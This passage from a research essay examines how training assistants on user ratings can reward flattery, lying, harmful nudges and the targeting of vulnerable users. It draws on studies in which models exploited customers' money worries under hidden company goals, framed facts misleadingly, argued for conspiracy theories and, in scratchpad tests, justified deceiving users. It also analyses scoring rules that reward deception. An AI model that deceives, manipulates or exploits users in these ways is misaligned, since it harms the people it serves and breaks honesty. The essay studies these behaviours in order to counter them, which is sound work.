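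These profiles are synthetic, and the experiment doesn't show that feedback training caused the effect. Still, a user profile is the same kind of information that the therapy model used to pick out its 2%, and these models already responded to it by agreeing more. Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately 14% of the time when the message signalled that the user was open to disagreement, and 34% of the time when it signalled that the user was not.

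## Which causal paths would have to be excluded, and what would be lost with them?

Before using a path-specific objective, a developer has to decide which causal paths from reply to rating should earn the assistant no credit. The two chains drawn earlier, one through the solved problem and one through the user's mood, are too coarse for this decision because they leave out what the user believes and what the user does afterward.

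A fuller diagram of one exchange has seven nodes. The user arrives with *traits*, such as needs, tastes, existing knowledge and a readiness to trust. The assistant writes a *reply*, which changes the user's *beliefs* and *mood*. Beliefs and mood shape a *decision*, such as to buy something or skip a pill, and the decision leads to an *outcome*. The user's *rating*, which is the assistant's reward, depends on beliefs and mood, and also on the outcome if the user waits long enough before rating.

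The user's traits have arrows to nearly everything, because people differ in how they take a reply and how they rate it. They also have an arrow into the reply, because the assistant can observe them in a stored profile or infer them from hints in the conversation. No arrow runs straight from the reply to the rating, since the user has to read the reply and form a view of it first. Hidden facts, such as an error message from a booking tool, help determine the outcome, and the assistant can often see them when the user can't.

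### Where the learned behaviours run

The behaviours that Williams and colleagues produced in training take different routes through this diagram:

- Flattery: reply → mood → rating
- False booking confirmation: reply → belief that the trip is booked → rating
- Talking the user out of a booking: reply → belief that the trip is a poor idea → decision not to book → rating
- Harmful nudge: reply → belief that the risk is small → decision to go ahead → pleasant experience → rating

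The false confirmation is rewarded because the traveller rates it before reaching the hotel desk. If users rated a week later, there would be an arrow from the outcome to the rating, and the lie would lose its reward. The harmful nudge depends on every link in the causal chain.

Good advice works through the same causal path, from belief to decision to outcome. For example, a user learns that a drug is dangerous with alcohol, skips the wine and feels fine the next day. Excluding that path would remove the reward for the warning as well as for the nudge.

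Flattery looks easier to isolate, because its effect on the user's mood seems separate from the help itself. There is good evidence that flattery earns higher ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People whose chatbot tended to endorse what they had done rated its replies about 9% higher in quality than people whose chatbot did not.

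That version also changed what people believed. On a seven-point scale, they rated themselves about one point higher for being in the right than the other group did, and about half a point lower for willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Its replies mentioned the other person and that person's point of view less often, so some of the effect may have come from what the replies left out. The experiment compared whole conversations, so it can't show how much of the 9% came from feeling good and how much from being newly convinced they were right. If much of it came from that conviction, excluding the path through mood would remove only part of the reward for flattery.

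An objective could also reward validation through users' trust. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' tastes as delicate but left loyalty as an approved path, assuming that a system may fairly win loyalty by giving good service. The people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments trusted the endorsing chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. A company that excluded mood but rewarded return visits would therefore still reward validation. The diagram shows which paths exist, but a person has to decide which are legitimate, and Farquhar and colleagues describe that as a complicated ethical decision.

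### Targeting: the motive and the ability

Targeting doesn't have a path of its own. It arises because the assistant sees the user's traits and can choose whichever route works best on that user. *Agent Incentives* has a test for when seeing something is worthwhile. An observation is *material* if losing it would lower the best reward the agent can expect:

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,]\;\text{without the observation}\;<\;\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\,\mathcal{U}\,]\;\text{with it}$$

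The notes on the therapy users in Williams and colleagues' study were material in this sense, because they helped the assistant single out the 2% who rewarded validation. If we hold everyone's mood at its default value, flattery no longer changes any score, so knowing who enjoys it no longer helps the assistant score higher.

The assistant can respond to a trait without observing it directly. *Agent Incentives* illustrates this with a university's grade predictor, which is given an applicant's high school but not the applicant's race. In the example, race influences which school people attend, and the school affects their later grades. The most accurate predictor uses the school and so responds indirectly to race. When Williams and colleagues removed the notes on their simulated users, the user's second message served as a similar proxy for the trait.

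Holding mood at its default still lets users' traits affect the reply, which is good for most purposes because a beginner and an expert need different explanations. But an assistant that keeps tracking those traits closely can still recognise users' weak points. Holding mood fixed removes one incentive to use that ability, but another can come from elsewhere.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, supplied such a motive in a hidden instruction. They set up 15 models as customer-service assistants and gave each a range of everyday choices between two options. They recorded which option each model recommended by default, then added a company instruction to get the customer to choose the other one. Each customer message had two versions that differed in one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right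 now". The researchers measured how often replies used that sentence as a reason to take the company's option, and how much more the instruction raised this rate for the vulnerable customer than for the comfortable one.

In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without the instruction, the model recommended the refund all 20 times. With it, the model cited the customer's tight finances as a reason to take the voucher.

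Across the nine open models, the share of replies that pushed the company's option rose from 13.9% to 54.1%. The instruction raised exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers with money trouble than for their matched controls, and by 6.7 points more for anxious customers. Twelve of the 15 models exploited one or both of these weaknesses. Adding a promise of 100 points for success and a request to consider what the customer believed, wanted and feared increased the two effects in the open models to 15.8 and 11.6 points.

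The tactics also varied with the weakness being exploited. When models exploited anxiety, they mostly offered emotional relief, which works through mood. When they exploited money trouble, they mostly recast the cost as a saving or an investment, which works through belief. An objective that excluded only mood would reward the second tactic as much as before.

These models got their motive from a prompt, so the study doesn't show what feedback training teaches. It also measured what the assistants wrote, not what real customers then did. Not every model used the ability. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction. GPT-5.4-mini pushed it more often, but the instruction increased its exploitation of money less for customers who were short of money than for those who weren't.

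### Two televisions

A small worked example shows what each exclusion does to the assistant's incentives. It uses the payoff scale from *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which trained chatbots to advise simulated shoppers. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the shopper could not. Buying nothing was worth 0 to the shopper, buying a product without the required feature was worth −1, and buying a suitable product was worth up to 1, depending on how its price compared with the cheapest suitable one. A model trained on shoppers' immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't.

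In the example, which uses invented values, a shopper needs 8K and is choosing between two televisions. She knows that exactly one of them has it and thinks either is equally likely. With 8K, the cheaper set X would be worth 0.9 to her and the more expensive set Y would be worth 0.6. Either set is worth −1 without it. The assistant knows that Y has 8K.

The shopper believes what the assistant tells her and buys whatever then looks best. Her rating equals what she expects her choice to be worth, plus 0.2 if the assistant has flattered her. After the default reply, which is polite and uninformative, X looks worth ½ × 0.9 − ½ × 1 = −0.05 and Y ½ × 0.6 − ½ × 1 = −0.2, so she buys nothing. In the truthful reply, the assistant tells her that Y is the set with 8K, and in the lie it tells her that X is.

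| Scoring rule | Default | Truth | Truth with flattery | Lie | Lie with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rating | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Mood held at default | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Mood and beliefs held at default | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mood held; new beliefs drive the purchase, default beliefs appraise it | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Mood held; the actual outcome appraises the purchase | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −1 | −1 |

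Under the plain rating, the best reply is a lie with flattery. The lie raises the rating because shoppers would rather believe that the cheap set has 8K than that the expensive one does. If X had been the set with 8K, the truth would have scored 0.9 and won. The assistant therefore learns from plain ratings to recommend X whatever the facts are. If each set has the feature half the time, that policy gets an average rating of 0.9 even without flattery, compared with 0.75 for honesty. But shoppers get an average value of −0.05, the same as if they had bought X without asking anyone, whereas honest advice would have given them 0.75.

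Real shoppers might learn to distrust an assistant that always recommends the cheap set. That would limit the lying without ending it. Suppose the assistant is honest whenever X has 8K, but when Y has it, falsely names X a fraction *q* of the time, and suppose the shopper knows *q* exactly. When she hears a recommendation of X, she now values it at

$$\frac{0.9-q}{1+q}$$

This stays above the 0.6 she would give to an honest recommendation of Y until *q* reaches about 0.19. The assistant can therefore gain by lying in nearly a fifth of the cases where Y is the right set, even if the shopper knows how often it lies. The betting game of Sahbane and colleagues works similarly. The player with the secret number can gain by misleading the other in only about one round in ten, so the other player still does best by trusting the signal.

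### Holding too little fixed

Holding mood at its default removes only the 0.2 for flattery, so the lie still scores 0.3 higher than the truth. A developer who tested this assistant only for flattery would see an improvement, but shoppers would still buy the wrong television.

The flattering and plain versions of each reply now score the same, so training pushes the assistant neither towards flattery nor away from it.

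Excluding mood loses little for someone buying a television. It loses more for someone who writes to the assistant the night after a funeral, because feeling a little less alone may be all the help they wanted. With mood held at its default, a kind reply scores no higher than a curt one that conveys the same information. The unwanted charm and the comfort removed would both be greatest in uses such as companionship, where Meta's assistant gained the most hearts.

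### Holding all belief fixed

If developers also hold beliefs at their default, lying no longer raises the score, but neither does any other reply. The score is computed as if the shopper still thought the odds were even and so bought nothing. Every reply therefore scores 0, and training doesn't favor one over another.

A better default doesn't fix this. Suppose the default reply came from a trusted older model that correctly named Y. The counterfactual shopper would then believe in Y and buy it, and every reply would score 0.6, including the lie. Whatever the new assistant wrote, it would get credit for the older model's advice.

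Sahbane and colleagues' path-specific agent learned nothing in the betting game because every signal earned it the same score.

Recommender systems would lose less than assistants. Under the redesign in *Agent Incentives*, a recommender can still learn plenty from the user's original opinions, because a football fan whose tastes never change still prefers some match reports to others. But an assistant's advice has no value if the user isn't allowed to learn from it.

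The problem also affects work that does its job whatever the user believes, such as a program that sorts the user's invoices. The user's rating of the program depends on whether they believe it works, and "beliefs" in the diagram include beliefs about the reply itself. If those beliefs also stay at their default, the rating can't reflect the program's quality. The developer would have to score the program in some other way, such as by running tests on it.

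### Letting beliefs act but not judge

A subtler option is to let the shopper act on her new beliefs but stop those beliefs from affecting her rating. Judea Pearl's definition of a path-specific effect, which Farquhar and colleagues use, permits this because it treats each arrow separately. The arrow from beliefs to decision can carry what the shopper believes after the actual reply, while the arrow from beliefs to rating carries what she would have believed after the default.

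Liang and colleagues give a reason for wanting such a split. In their analysis, the user's state of mind after the conversation should influence what happens only through what the user does. It should not contaminate the estimate of how well any given action will turn out. Ordinary feedback breaks this rule, as a comparison of two values shows:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[EU(s,z)\big]\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P^{W}}\big[EU(s,z)\big]$$

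Here *z* is the user's state of mind after the conversation, *s* is the state of the world, and *EU* is what the user can expect to gain by acting on *z* if the world is in state *s*. In both formulas, *z* determines what she buys. In the foresight value, *z* also determines *b*, the odds she uses to judge her purchase, so a lie can raise the foresight value without leading her to a better television. The hindsight value uses odds from a model of the world, *P^W*, which the developer can keep separate from anything the assistant wrote.

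The default-belief rule in the table also uses odds that the reply can't affect, but they are the even odds of someone who knows nothing about the sets. At those odds, a truthful reply scores −0.2 because it leads the shopper to buy Y, and a lie scores −0.05 because it leads her to buy X. The assistant therefore scores best by saying nothing useful, and if it must recommend a set, it scores better by lying.

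Under this rule, no advice can score higher than the default reply as long as the user chooses sensibly by her own beliefs. The default shopper already makes the best choice she can given her default beliefs, and the rule scores every reply by those same beliefs, so a reply that changes her choice can at best tie. Suppose she had started out 80% confident in Y. She would have bought Y unaided, at an expected value of 0.28. The rule would then penalize the lie, which would score −0.62, but the truth would score 0.28, the same as the default reply.

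### Judging by the outcome

Replacing the default odds with the facts ranks the replies correctly. The truth scores 0.6, silence scores 0 and the lie scores −1. If X had been the set with 8K, the honest reply would again have scored highest, at 0.9. The approved path now runs from reply through belief and decision to outcome, and neither the shopper's mood nor her opinion of her purchase can add to the score.

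To use this rule, someone other than the shopper has to know, though not with certainty, how the purchase turned out. Let *p* be the evaluator's confidence that Y has 8K. Sending the shopper to Y then scores 0.6*p* − (1 − *p*), and sending her to X scores 0.9(1 − *p*) − *p*. The truth scores higher than the lie once *p* passes about 0.54, but it doesn't score higher than silence until *p* passes 0.625. An evaluator who is only 60% sure that Y has 8K will therefore train the assistant to keep quiet, even when Y does have it.

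The evaluator can look up a television's specification. Finding out whether a user was right to leave a job or a marriage is much harder and may take years. Liang and colleagues propose simulating the outcome and showing it to the evaluator before asking for feedback.

The evaluator also has to measure the outcome late enough, or with enough information, to detect the harm. In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, users who took the harmful step came back pleased. An outcome score taken at that point would reward the nudge, since a transplant patient who skips a day of medication may well have a pleasant day.

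Scoring the assistant on a complete and accurate record of the outcome would still reward one kind of deception. Suppose that the shopper hesitates over Y's price, so that the plain truth persuades her to buy it only 70% of the time. Telling the truth then scores 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 on average. If the assistant falsely adds that this is the last one in stock, and that always persuades her, the score rises to 0.6. She gets a television that suits her, but the assistant learns to invent shortages. The models in Williams and colleagues' scratchpad tests justified deceiving users as being for their own good, and here the scoring rule would reward deception of that kind.

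A developer who objects to a lie even when it ends well has to object to the false belief itself, whatever its consequences. Sahbane and colleagues tested a method that does this, which they call shielding. Training starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it with a higher-scoring one only if the new policy passes a check for deception. A policy fails if one player intentionally causes the other's decision, the other player holds a false belief, and the first player doesn't share that belief. The invented shortage would meet all three conditions.

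The shield did better than the path-specific objective in the betting game because it leaves the path through belief open. The player with the secret number learned to report it honestly and earned as much as an honest player can. But the check requires establishing what each side believes and intends. Sahbane and colleagues' program did this by testing every possible setting of games with a few variables, and they warn that this may become intractable in larger games.

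## Can informing and manipulating be given separate paths in a conversation?

Holding all of a user's beliefs at their default removes the reward for teaching as well as the reward for lying, while letting the beliefs vary with the reply keeps both. The obvious fix is to split a node of the diagram in two, so that training can credit one half and ignore the other. A developer could split the reply into what it tells the user and how it sounds, or split the user's beliefs into those formed by weighing reasons and those formed by pressure or an exploited bias.

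### Content and manner

Call the information in a reply its content, *c*, and its tone, warmth and polish its manner, *m*. A path-specific objective that approves only content would give the reply the score

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,R(c,\bar m)\,\right]$$

which is the average rating *R* that users would give the same content in a default manner *m̄*. Unlike the mood of a counterfactual user, this is something a developer can measure. A second model could rewrite every candidate reply in the same flat voice, and users would rate only the rewritten version. They can't reward charm they never see.

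Splitting a reply into content and manner is meaningful only if each can be changed without changing the other, and each affects the rating through its own path.

Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, formalize the requirement that one part of a text can change alone as an assumption called separability. Their main example uses an earlier experiment in which 1,886 voters rated politicians' biographies from 0 to 100, and they ask how much a military background improves the ratings. Biographies that mention military service also differ in education, family and length, so comparing average ratings won't isolate its effect. Under separability, the rest of the text doesn't determine whether the feature is present, and adding or removing the feature doesn't alter the rest. A researcher must be able to imagine each biography with and without military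 service while everything else stays the same. Having a language model write both versions doesn't guarantee this, because the model has learned which details tend to occur together and may change several at once.

Chat replies often break this assumption. Calling a business plan brilliant is warm, but it is also a claim about the plan. "See a doctor today" and "it might be worth seeing a doctor at some point" differ in tone, but they also imply different levels of danger. Confidence, hedging and urgency all convey information, so a rewrite that removed them would lose some of the content.

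The requirement of separate paths fails more clearly, because content and manner both affect the user's beliefs and mood. A confident tone makes a claim easier to believe, and good news lifts the user's mood even when the assistant delivers it drily. A reply could therefore still earn a better rating by telling the user what they want to hear.

### Estimating what style adds

A developer could instead leave the replies unchanged, estimate how much of each original rating came from style, and subtract that part. This is difficult because style and content are correlated. Suppose a plain correction gets a thumbs-up 40% of the time, a warm tone adds 5 percentage points, and agreeing with the user adds 30. If 80% of warm replies agree with the user but only 20% of plain ones do, warm replies will average 69% and plain ones 46%. A developer who simply compared these averages would attribute 23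 points to warmth, more than four times its real effect.

Comparing warm replies with plain ones separately within the group that agrees and the group that corrects gives the right answer for the effect of warmth, 5 points. But if every warm reply agreed and every plain one corrected, the gap would be 35 points, and no amount of data could show how much of it was due to warmth. In *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026) found significant bias of this kind in simple estimates and reduced it by adjusting for the other information in the text.

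An early attempt to define the effect of style came from Zhang, Wang and Dhillon (2024), in *Causal Inference for Human-Language Model Collaboration*. They studied people who edit a language model's drafts and want to know which edits help. The effect of one exact wording is nearly impossible to estimate, because most strings of words never occur in the data. It would also be little use to know, since a sentence about a prince's proposal won't improve an essay on animals. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the *incremental stylistic effect*, which for a single edit is

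$$\text{ISE}=\lim_{\delta\to 0}\frac{\mathbb{E}[\,Y(f+\delta)\,]-\mathbb{E}[\,Y(f)\,]}{\delta}$$

Here *f* is the text's score on some style, such as formality, and *Y* is the outcome, such as a quality rating. The formula gives the change in the average outcome per unit of style, for a very small shift in style. Researchers can estimate it from past conversations if the records include everything that influenced both the edit and the outcome, and if the style change could have occurred in any of the contexts. On three datasets, the method predicted the results of alternative edits better than competing methods did.

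However, the definition doesn't hold content fixed, because *Y*(*f*) is an average over the texts people actually write at a given level of formality. If formal replies to a certain kind of question also tend to be more cautious, the extra caution counts as part of the effect of formality.

Wibisono and Wang (2026), in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments*, search a text for the feature that most affects an outcome, looking only at the part the writer is free to change. In a test with online comments, where the researchers had made formality determine the outcome, the method recovered most of the effect. It scored 1.4 on a measure where a perfect split by formality would have scored 2.0 and the best split by topic scored 0.24.

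Separating style from content proved harder. Wibisono and Wang tested two existing tools that convert a text into numbers meant to capture only its style. They used short reviews that were positive or negative and about food or drink. A classifier given only the "style" numbers could tell food from drink 96 or 97% of the time. Their own method separated style from content in controlled examples but failed on news headlines. It also assumes that any content can occur with any style, which would be false if, say, all the positive reviews were about food. *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2026) derives a similar requirement for texts that come in successive segments, as conversations do.

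Wibisono and Wang don't think there is one correct boundary between content and style. Changing a review from positive to negative changes what it tells the reader, even though researchers usually treat sentiment as style. Wibisono and Wang therefore let each application define what must stay fixed. That works for a lecturer who wants a livelier course description without changing the syllabus. But for an assistant, deciding what counts as content means deciding which influences on the user are legitimate, which is the question that separating content from style was supposed to settle.

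### Lies and omissions are content

Even a perfect separation of content from manner would not prevent the worst behaviour. The lie about which television has 8K is in the content, so it would earn the same reward however plainly it was written. The same is true of omitting the warning about a skipped transplant drug. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts deception into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion", which means true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication. Holding an assistant's manner fixed could help only with part of the last category.

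That part may be large. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model configurations the same six true facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable. Each model wrote one neutral summary and one on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrolment. Across 160 scenarios, the models hardly ever left out unfavourable facts to suit the institution. More often, they moved the favourable facts forward and softened the rest, for example by changing a maximum cost of $8,900 to "just $8,900". On a framing scale from −1 to 1, the institution's goal shifted summaries in its favour by 0.15 to 0.30.

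A rewriter that removed slanted wording would undo much of this. It would still have to put the facts in order, and that order depends on what matters most to the reader. If only content could raise its rating, an assistant in training would also have a reason to choose its facts more selectively, even though the models in JANUS seldom did so when a prompt gave them the goal.

Other experiments show how much a chatbot can persuade people with selected facts. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a version of GPT-4o argue for or against it. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

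| Version of GPT-4o | False claims when arguing for the theory | Rise in belief when arguing for it | Fall in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 26.5% | 13.6 points | 12.1 points |
| Standard | 22.8% | 11.9 points | 12.9 points |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | 5.9% | 4.6 points | 11.0 points |

Instructing the model to be accurate cut the promotion of conspiracies by roughly two-thirds and barely affected the debunking. Part of the drop came from the 15% of conversations in which the model didn't argue for the theory as assigned, and often argued against it. When it did argue for the theory, it had 64% of the standard model's effect while making mostly accurate claims. It could select suggestive facts, leave out context, and place true statements side by side so that they implied something false. Costello and colleagues distinguish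 the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion, and fact-checking claims one by one tests only their local truth.

*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) gives a smaller example, set in an invented scenario where cutting out carbohydrates does boost energy. A chatbot playing a nutritionist tells a patient that many people find a balanced diet with carbohydrates works better. Comparing the patient's resulting beliefs with the facts of the scenario caught this sentence, but counting false statements and rating deceptiveness both missed it. This suggests looking for manipulation in the user's beliefs rather than in the text.

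### Splitting beliefs by how they were formed

Many philosophers distinguish rational persuasion from manipulation by how each changes a person's mind. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) adopts this distinction in a large evaluation for Google DeepMind. Rational persuasion offers facts, reasons and evidence, and it succeeds only if they hold up under the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. If developers could tell the resulting beliefs apart during training, they could approve the path through reasoned beliefs and hold the other beliefs at their default.

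The evaluation involved 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, in nine studies covering public policy, finance and health. Participants gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two investment funds they preferred. Some then talked with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges, while a control group turned over cards with arguments for one side. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy. In one condition, it was also instructed to use particular manipulative tactics. In another, it was given no tactics and was instructed not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

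Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had a chance to act on it. For example, they could sign a petition or spend part of their bonus on a donation, an investment or a food supplement. The charities, funds and supplements were fictitious, but participants learned this only at the end.

To measure manipulation in the text, Akbulut and colleagues had a language model look for eight cues in the policy conversations. The cues were appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the model being tested was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only its goal.

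A more than threefold increase in manipulative replies made no clear difference to how far people moved. In the policy studies, both versions of the model beat the cards on three of the four measures, and neither version was significantly more effective than the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less movement towards the model's position, while maligning others and sowing doubt about the person's surroundings were correlated with more. These are only correlations, and the model might appeal to guilt because the conversation is already going badly. In finance and health, where nobody counted the manipulative cues, the instruction to manipulate did increase some changes of belief.

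The evaluation measures manipulative text and changes of mind separately, but it doesn't show how much of a change came from manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes people who were moved by a good argument. Applying a path-specific objective would require knowing how much of a user's new belief came from evidence and how much from fear. The eight cues also leave out flattery and selective omission, two of the tactics that user feedback is most likely to reward.

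### How much persuasion comes from information?

If chatbots persuade people mainly by informing them, a developer might be able to approve the whole path through belief and lose little. Experiments on political persuasion give this idea some support. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The model argued for a set position, with instructions either to use one of eight strategies or simply to be as persuasive as it could. Supplying facts and evidence was the most effective strategy, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction. Moral reframing did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the conversation to the person added less than half a point.

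Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion across the experiment's conditions, and 75% among models that had gone through their developers' own training.

The extra claims were less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81% of claims as accurate overall. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction to use facts raised the number of claims per conversation from under 10 to over 25, while the share that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. If we take the counts as 10 and 25, the number of accurate claims roughly doubled and the number of inaccurate ones more than quadrupled.

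Training for persuasion had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind, then used it to choose the best of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. In the open Llama models, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points, added about one claim per conversation, and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product of selecting for persuasion, because telling a model to fabricate information produced more false claims but no more persuasion.

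A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), looked more closely at why the number of claims matters. It compared chatbots with elite debaters, among others, and the chatbots won by 4.6 points. When the researchers limited a chatbot to messages of human length at human speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. Across all the persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners also judged accuracy poorly. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had made things up.

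This has several possible explanations. Each claim may add a little evidence for the listener to weigh. A long list may also be more likely to include the one argument that a particular listener finds convincing. Or listeners may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. Weighing evidence is rational persuasion, while being swayed by the length of the list looks like an exploited bias, and we can't tell from the experiment which was at work. The effect's durability is weak evidence that listeners thought about the arguments, since opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster. The chatbots kept 14% of their effect five to ten months later, while human persuaders kept only 5%.

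A conversation can also affect what people do without changing their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured whether a conversation made people sign a real petition. In the second of two studies, conversations raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points on average. Supplying information about the issue was among the best of the strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting signatures, at 16.2 points. A strategy that combined all the methods gained 23.7 points. Across the strategies, the effect on opinions didn't predict the effect on signing. The gains in signatures came mostly from people who already supported the cause. An objective that sorted beliefs perfectly would still reward anything that got these supporters to act, including both harmless help with making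 a plan and pressure they would later resent.

### Can labels on the text do the job?

Training could do without the split in beliefs and penalise replies that a judge labels manipulative. This is attractive because a judge can read a reply, while nobody can observe the user's reasoning. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to get around their judgment. If so, it hardly matters that manipulative cues poorly predict whether people change their minds, since an assistant shouldn't use them anyway.

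The conspiracy experiments strengthen this case. The instruction to be accurate did not depend on the listener, yet it weakened the misleading arguments far more than the honest ones. In a further experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed four newer models to invent evidence. GPT-5.2 argued for the conspiracy theory in only 21% of the conversations where it was told to, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points on average. The other three models complied at least 88% of the time. This difference suggests that a developer can build such a constraint into a model.

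The opposing view is that manipulation depends on the listener, so no fixed labelling of the text can capture it. Ward and colleagues mention a definition of manipulation as intentional and covert influence, including appeals to a user's biases and emotions. A reader of their post objected that anything can appeal to the biases of the wrong person. For example, "The sale ends tonight", if true, is useful to someone who has already decided to buy, but it may be the only reason someone who panics at deadlines makes the purchase.

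Several results fit this view. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, even though the chatbot had no information about who had been told. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued. Imai and Nakamura must assume that a text alone determines whether it has the feature under study. They note that this assumption fails when readers perceive the same text differently, in which case they need a separate method for features as readers perceive them.

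Whether a message deceives depends on what the listener expects. *Truth and Deception* (2026) models a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to interpret the message. A receiver who expects exaggeration and allows for it isn't deceived by it, but can be deceived by a message that is literally true. If every estate agent calls small flats "cosy", a buyer who reads "small" may imagine a flat even smaller than the real one. In the model, penalising literal untruth more heavily reduces the sender's bias but also makes messages less precise. Penalising deception more heavily makes messages more informative but leaves more of the bias that receivers can predict.

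Defenders of labelling can answer that the judge could read the whole conversation and label the reply as addressed to this user, rather than label the text alone. There is some evidence that a learned score can depend on context in this way. In one of Wibisono and Wang's tests, formal comments did better in threads where people wanted advice, and informal ones did better in casual threads. Their method learned this reversal, giving formal comments an average score of 0.85 in the advice threads and 0.22 in the casual ones. A judge might similarly learn to label a deadline as information for most shoppers but as pressure for a shopper who has just described a panic attack.

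This is a good answer for weaknesses that are visible in the conversation. It also suggests that labels are worth training on where they depend least on the listener. An invented deadline or a false promise is objectionable whoever reads it, and a judge can often check it against the facts. Outside those cases, an assistant trained against the judge is likely to find tactics that the judge misses, as the booking assistant did. Based on the persuasion experiments, it could, for example, make more claims, each defensible on its own but chosen for its effect.

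A true sentence can also inform and pressure someone at once. Suppose a person reads that a fare goes up at midnight, correctly concludes that waiting will cost more, and also feels rushed into a trip they had doubts about. Their belief is accurate and well founded, so no label on the sentence or the belief will separate the two influences. To work out how much each contributed to the purchase, the judge would have to know whether the person would have bought the ticket after learning the same fact without feeling rushed.

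## Can anyone know how the user would have reacted to a different reply?

To compute a path-specific score, a developer needs the rating a user would have given in a state of mind they were never in. Logs don't contain that rating, because the assistant sends only one reply at each point in a conversation. If a user buys an airline ticket after reading that the fare goes up at midnight, nobody sees what the same user would have done after a reply that left out the deadline. Sending the other reply afterwards doesn't help, because the user has already read about the deadline.

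### What random assignment adds

A company can learn more by choosing replies at random. If it sends reply 1 to half the users who ask a certain question and reply 0 to the rest, the two groups will be alike on average in everything except the reply. The difference between the groups' average ratings is then the average total effect of sending reply 1 instead of reply 0.

That average is compatible with very different effects on individuals. Suppose a warm reply gets a thumbs-up from 60% of users and a plain one from 50%. The experiment would give those percentages whether the warmth won over 10% of users and put off nobody, or won over 50% and put off 40%.

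The average also combines the effects of every path from reply to rating. To isolate one path, the company has to change something other than the reply, or compare replies that differ only in ways that affect the rating through that path.

### When users write the prompts

Unlike the data from such experiments, most preference data comes from users who type a question and pick one of two answers the system generates. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) lists three conditions under which such data would show what causes people's choices. The recorded choice must be the one the person would make on seeing those texts. Nothing unrecorded may influence both which texts a person sees and which they prefer. And every combination of prompt and replies must have some chance of occurring.

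The condition about unrecorded influences easily fails when users write their own prompts. Medical experts, for example, ask more specialised questions than other people, so they receive more technical answers, and they also like technical answers more. A reward model trained on their choices may predict that everyone who asks about medicine will like jargon.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much damage this can do, using a public dataset in which some prompts ask for help and others try to draw out harmful replies. Each example had one label for which reply was more helpful and another for which was more harmless. They varied how often the rater's goal matched the type of prompt, then trained three reward models that took the rater's goal as an input. When the match was perfect in training, all three did well on new examples of the same kind. But on mismatched examples, such as a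 rater who wanted helpfulness judging replies to a harmful prompt, their accuracy fell to just under 55%, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the training data included more mismatched examples. A design that discouraged encoding the rater's goal in the model's representation of the text also helped, especially when the match was strong but not perfect.

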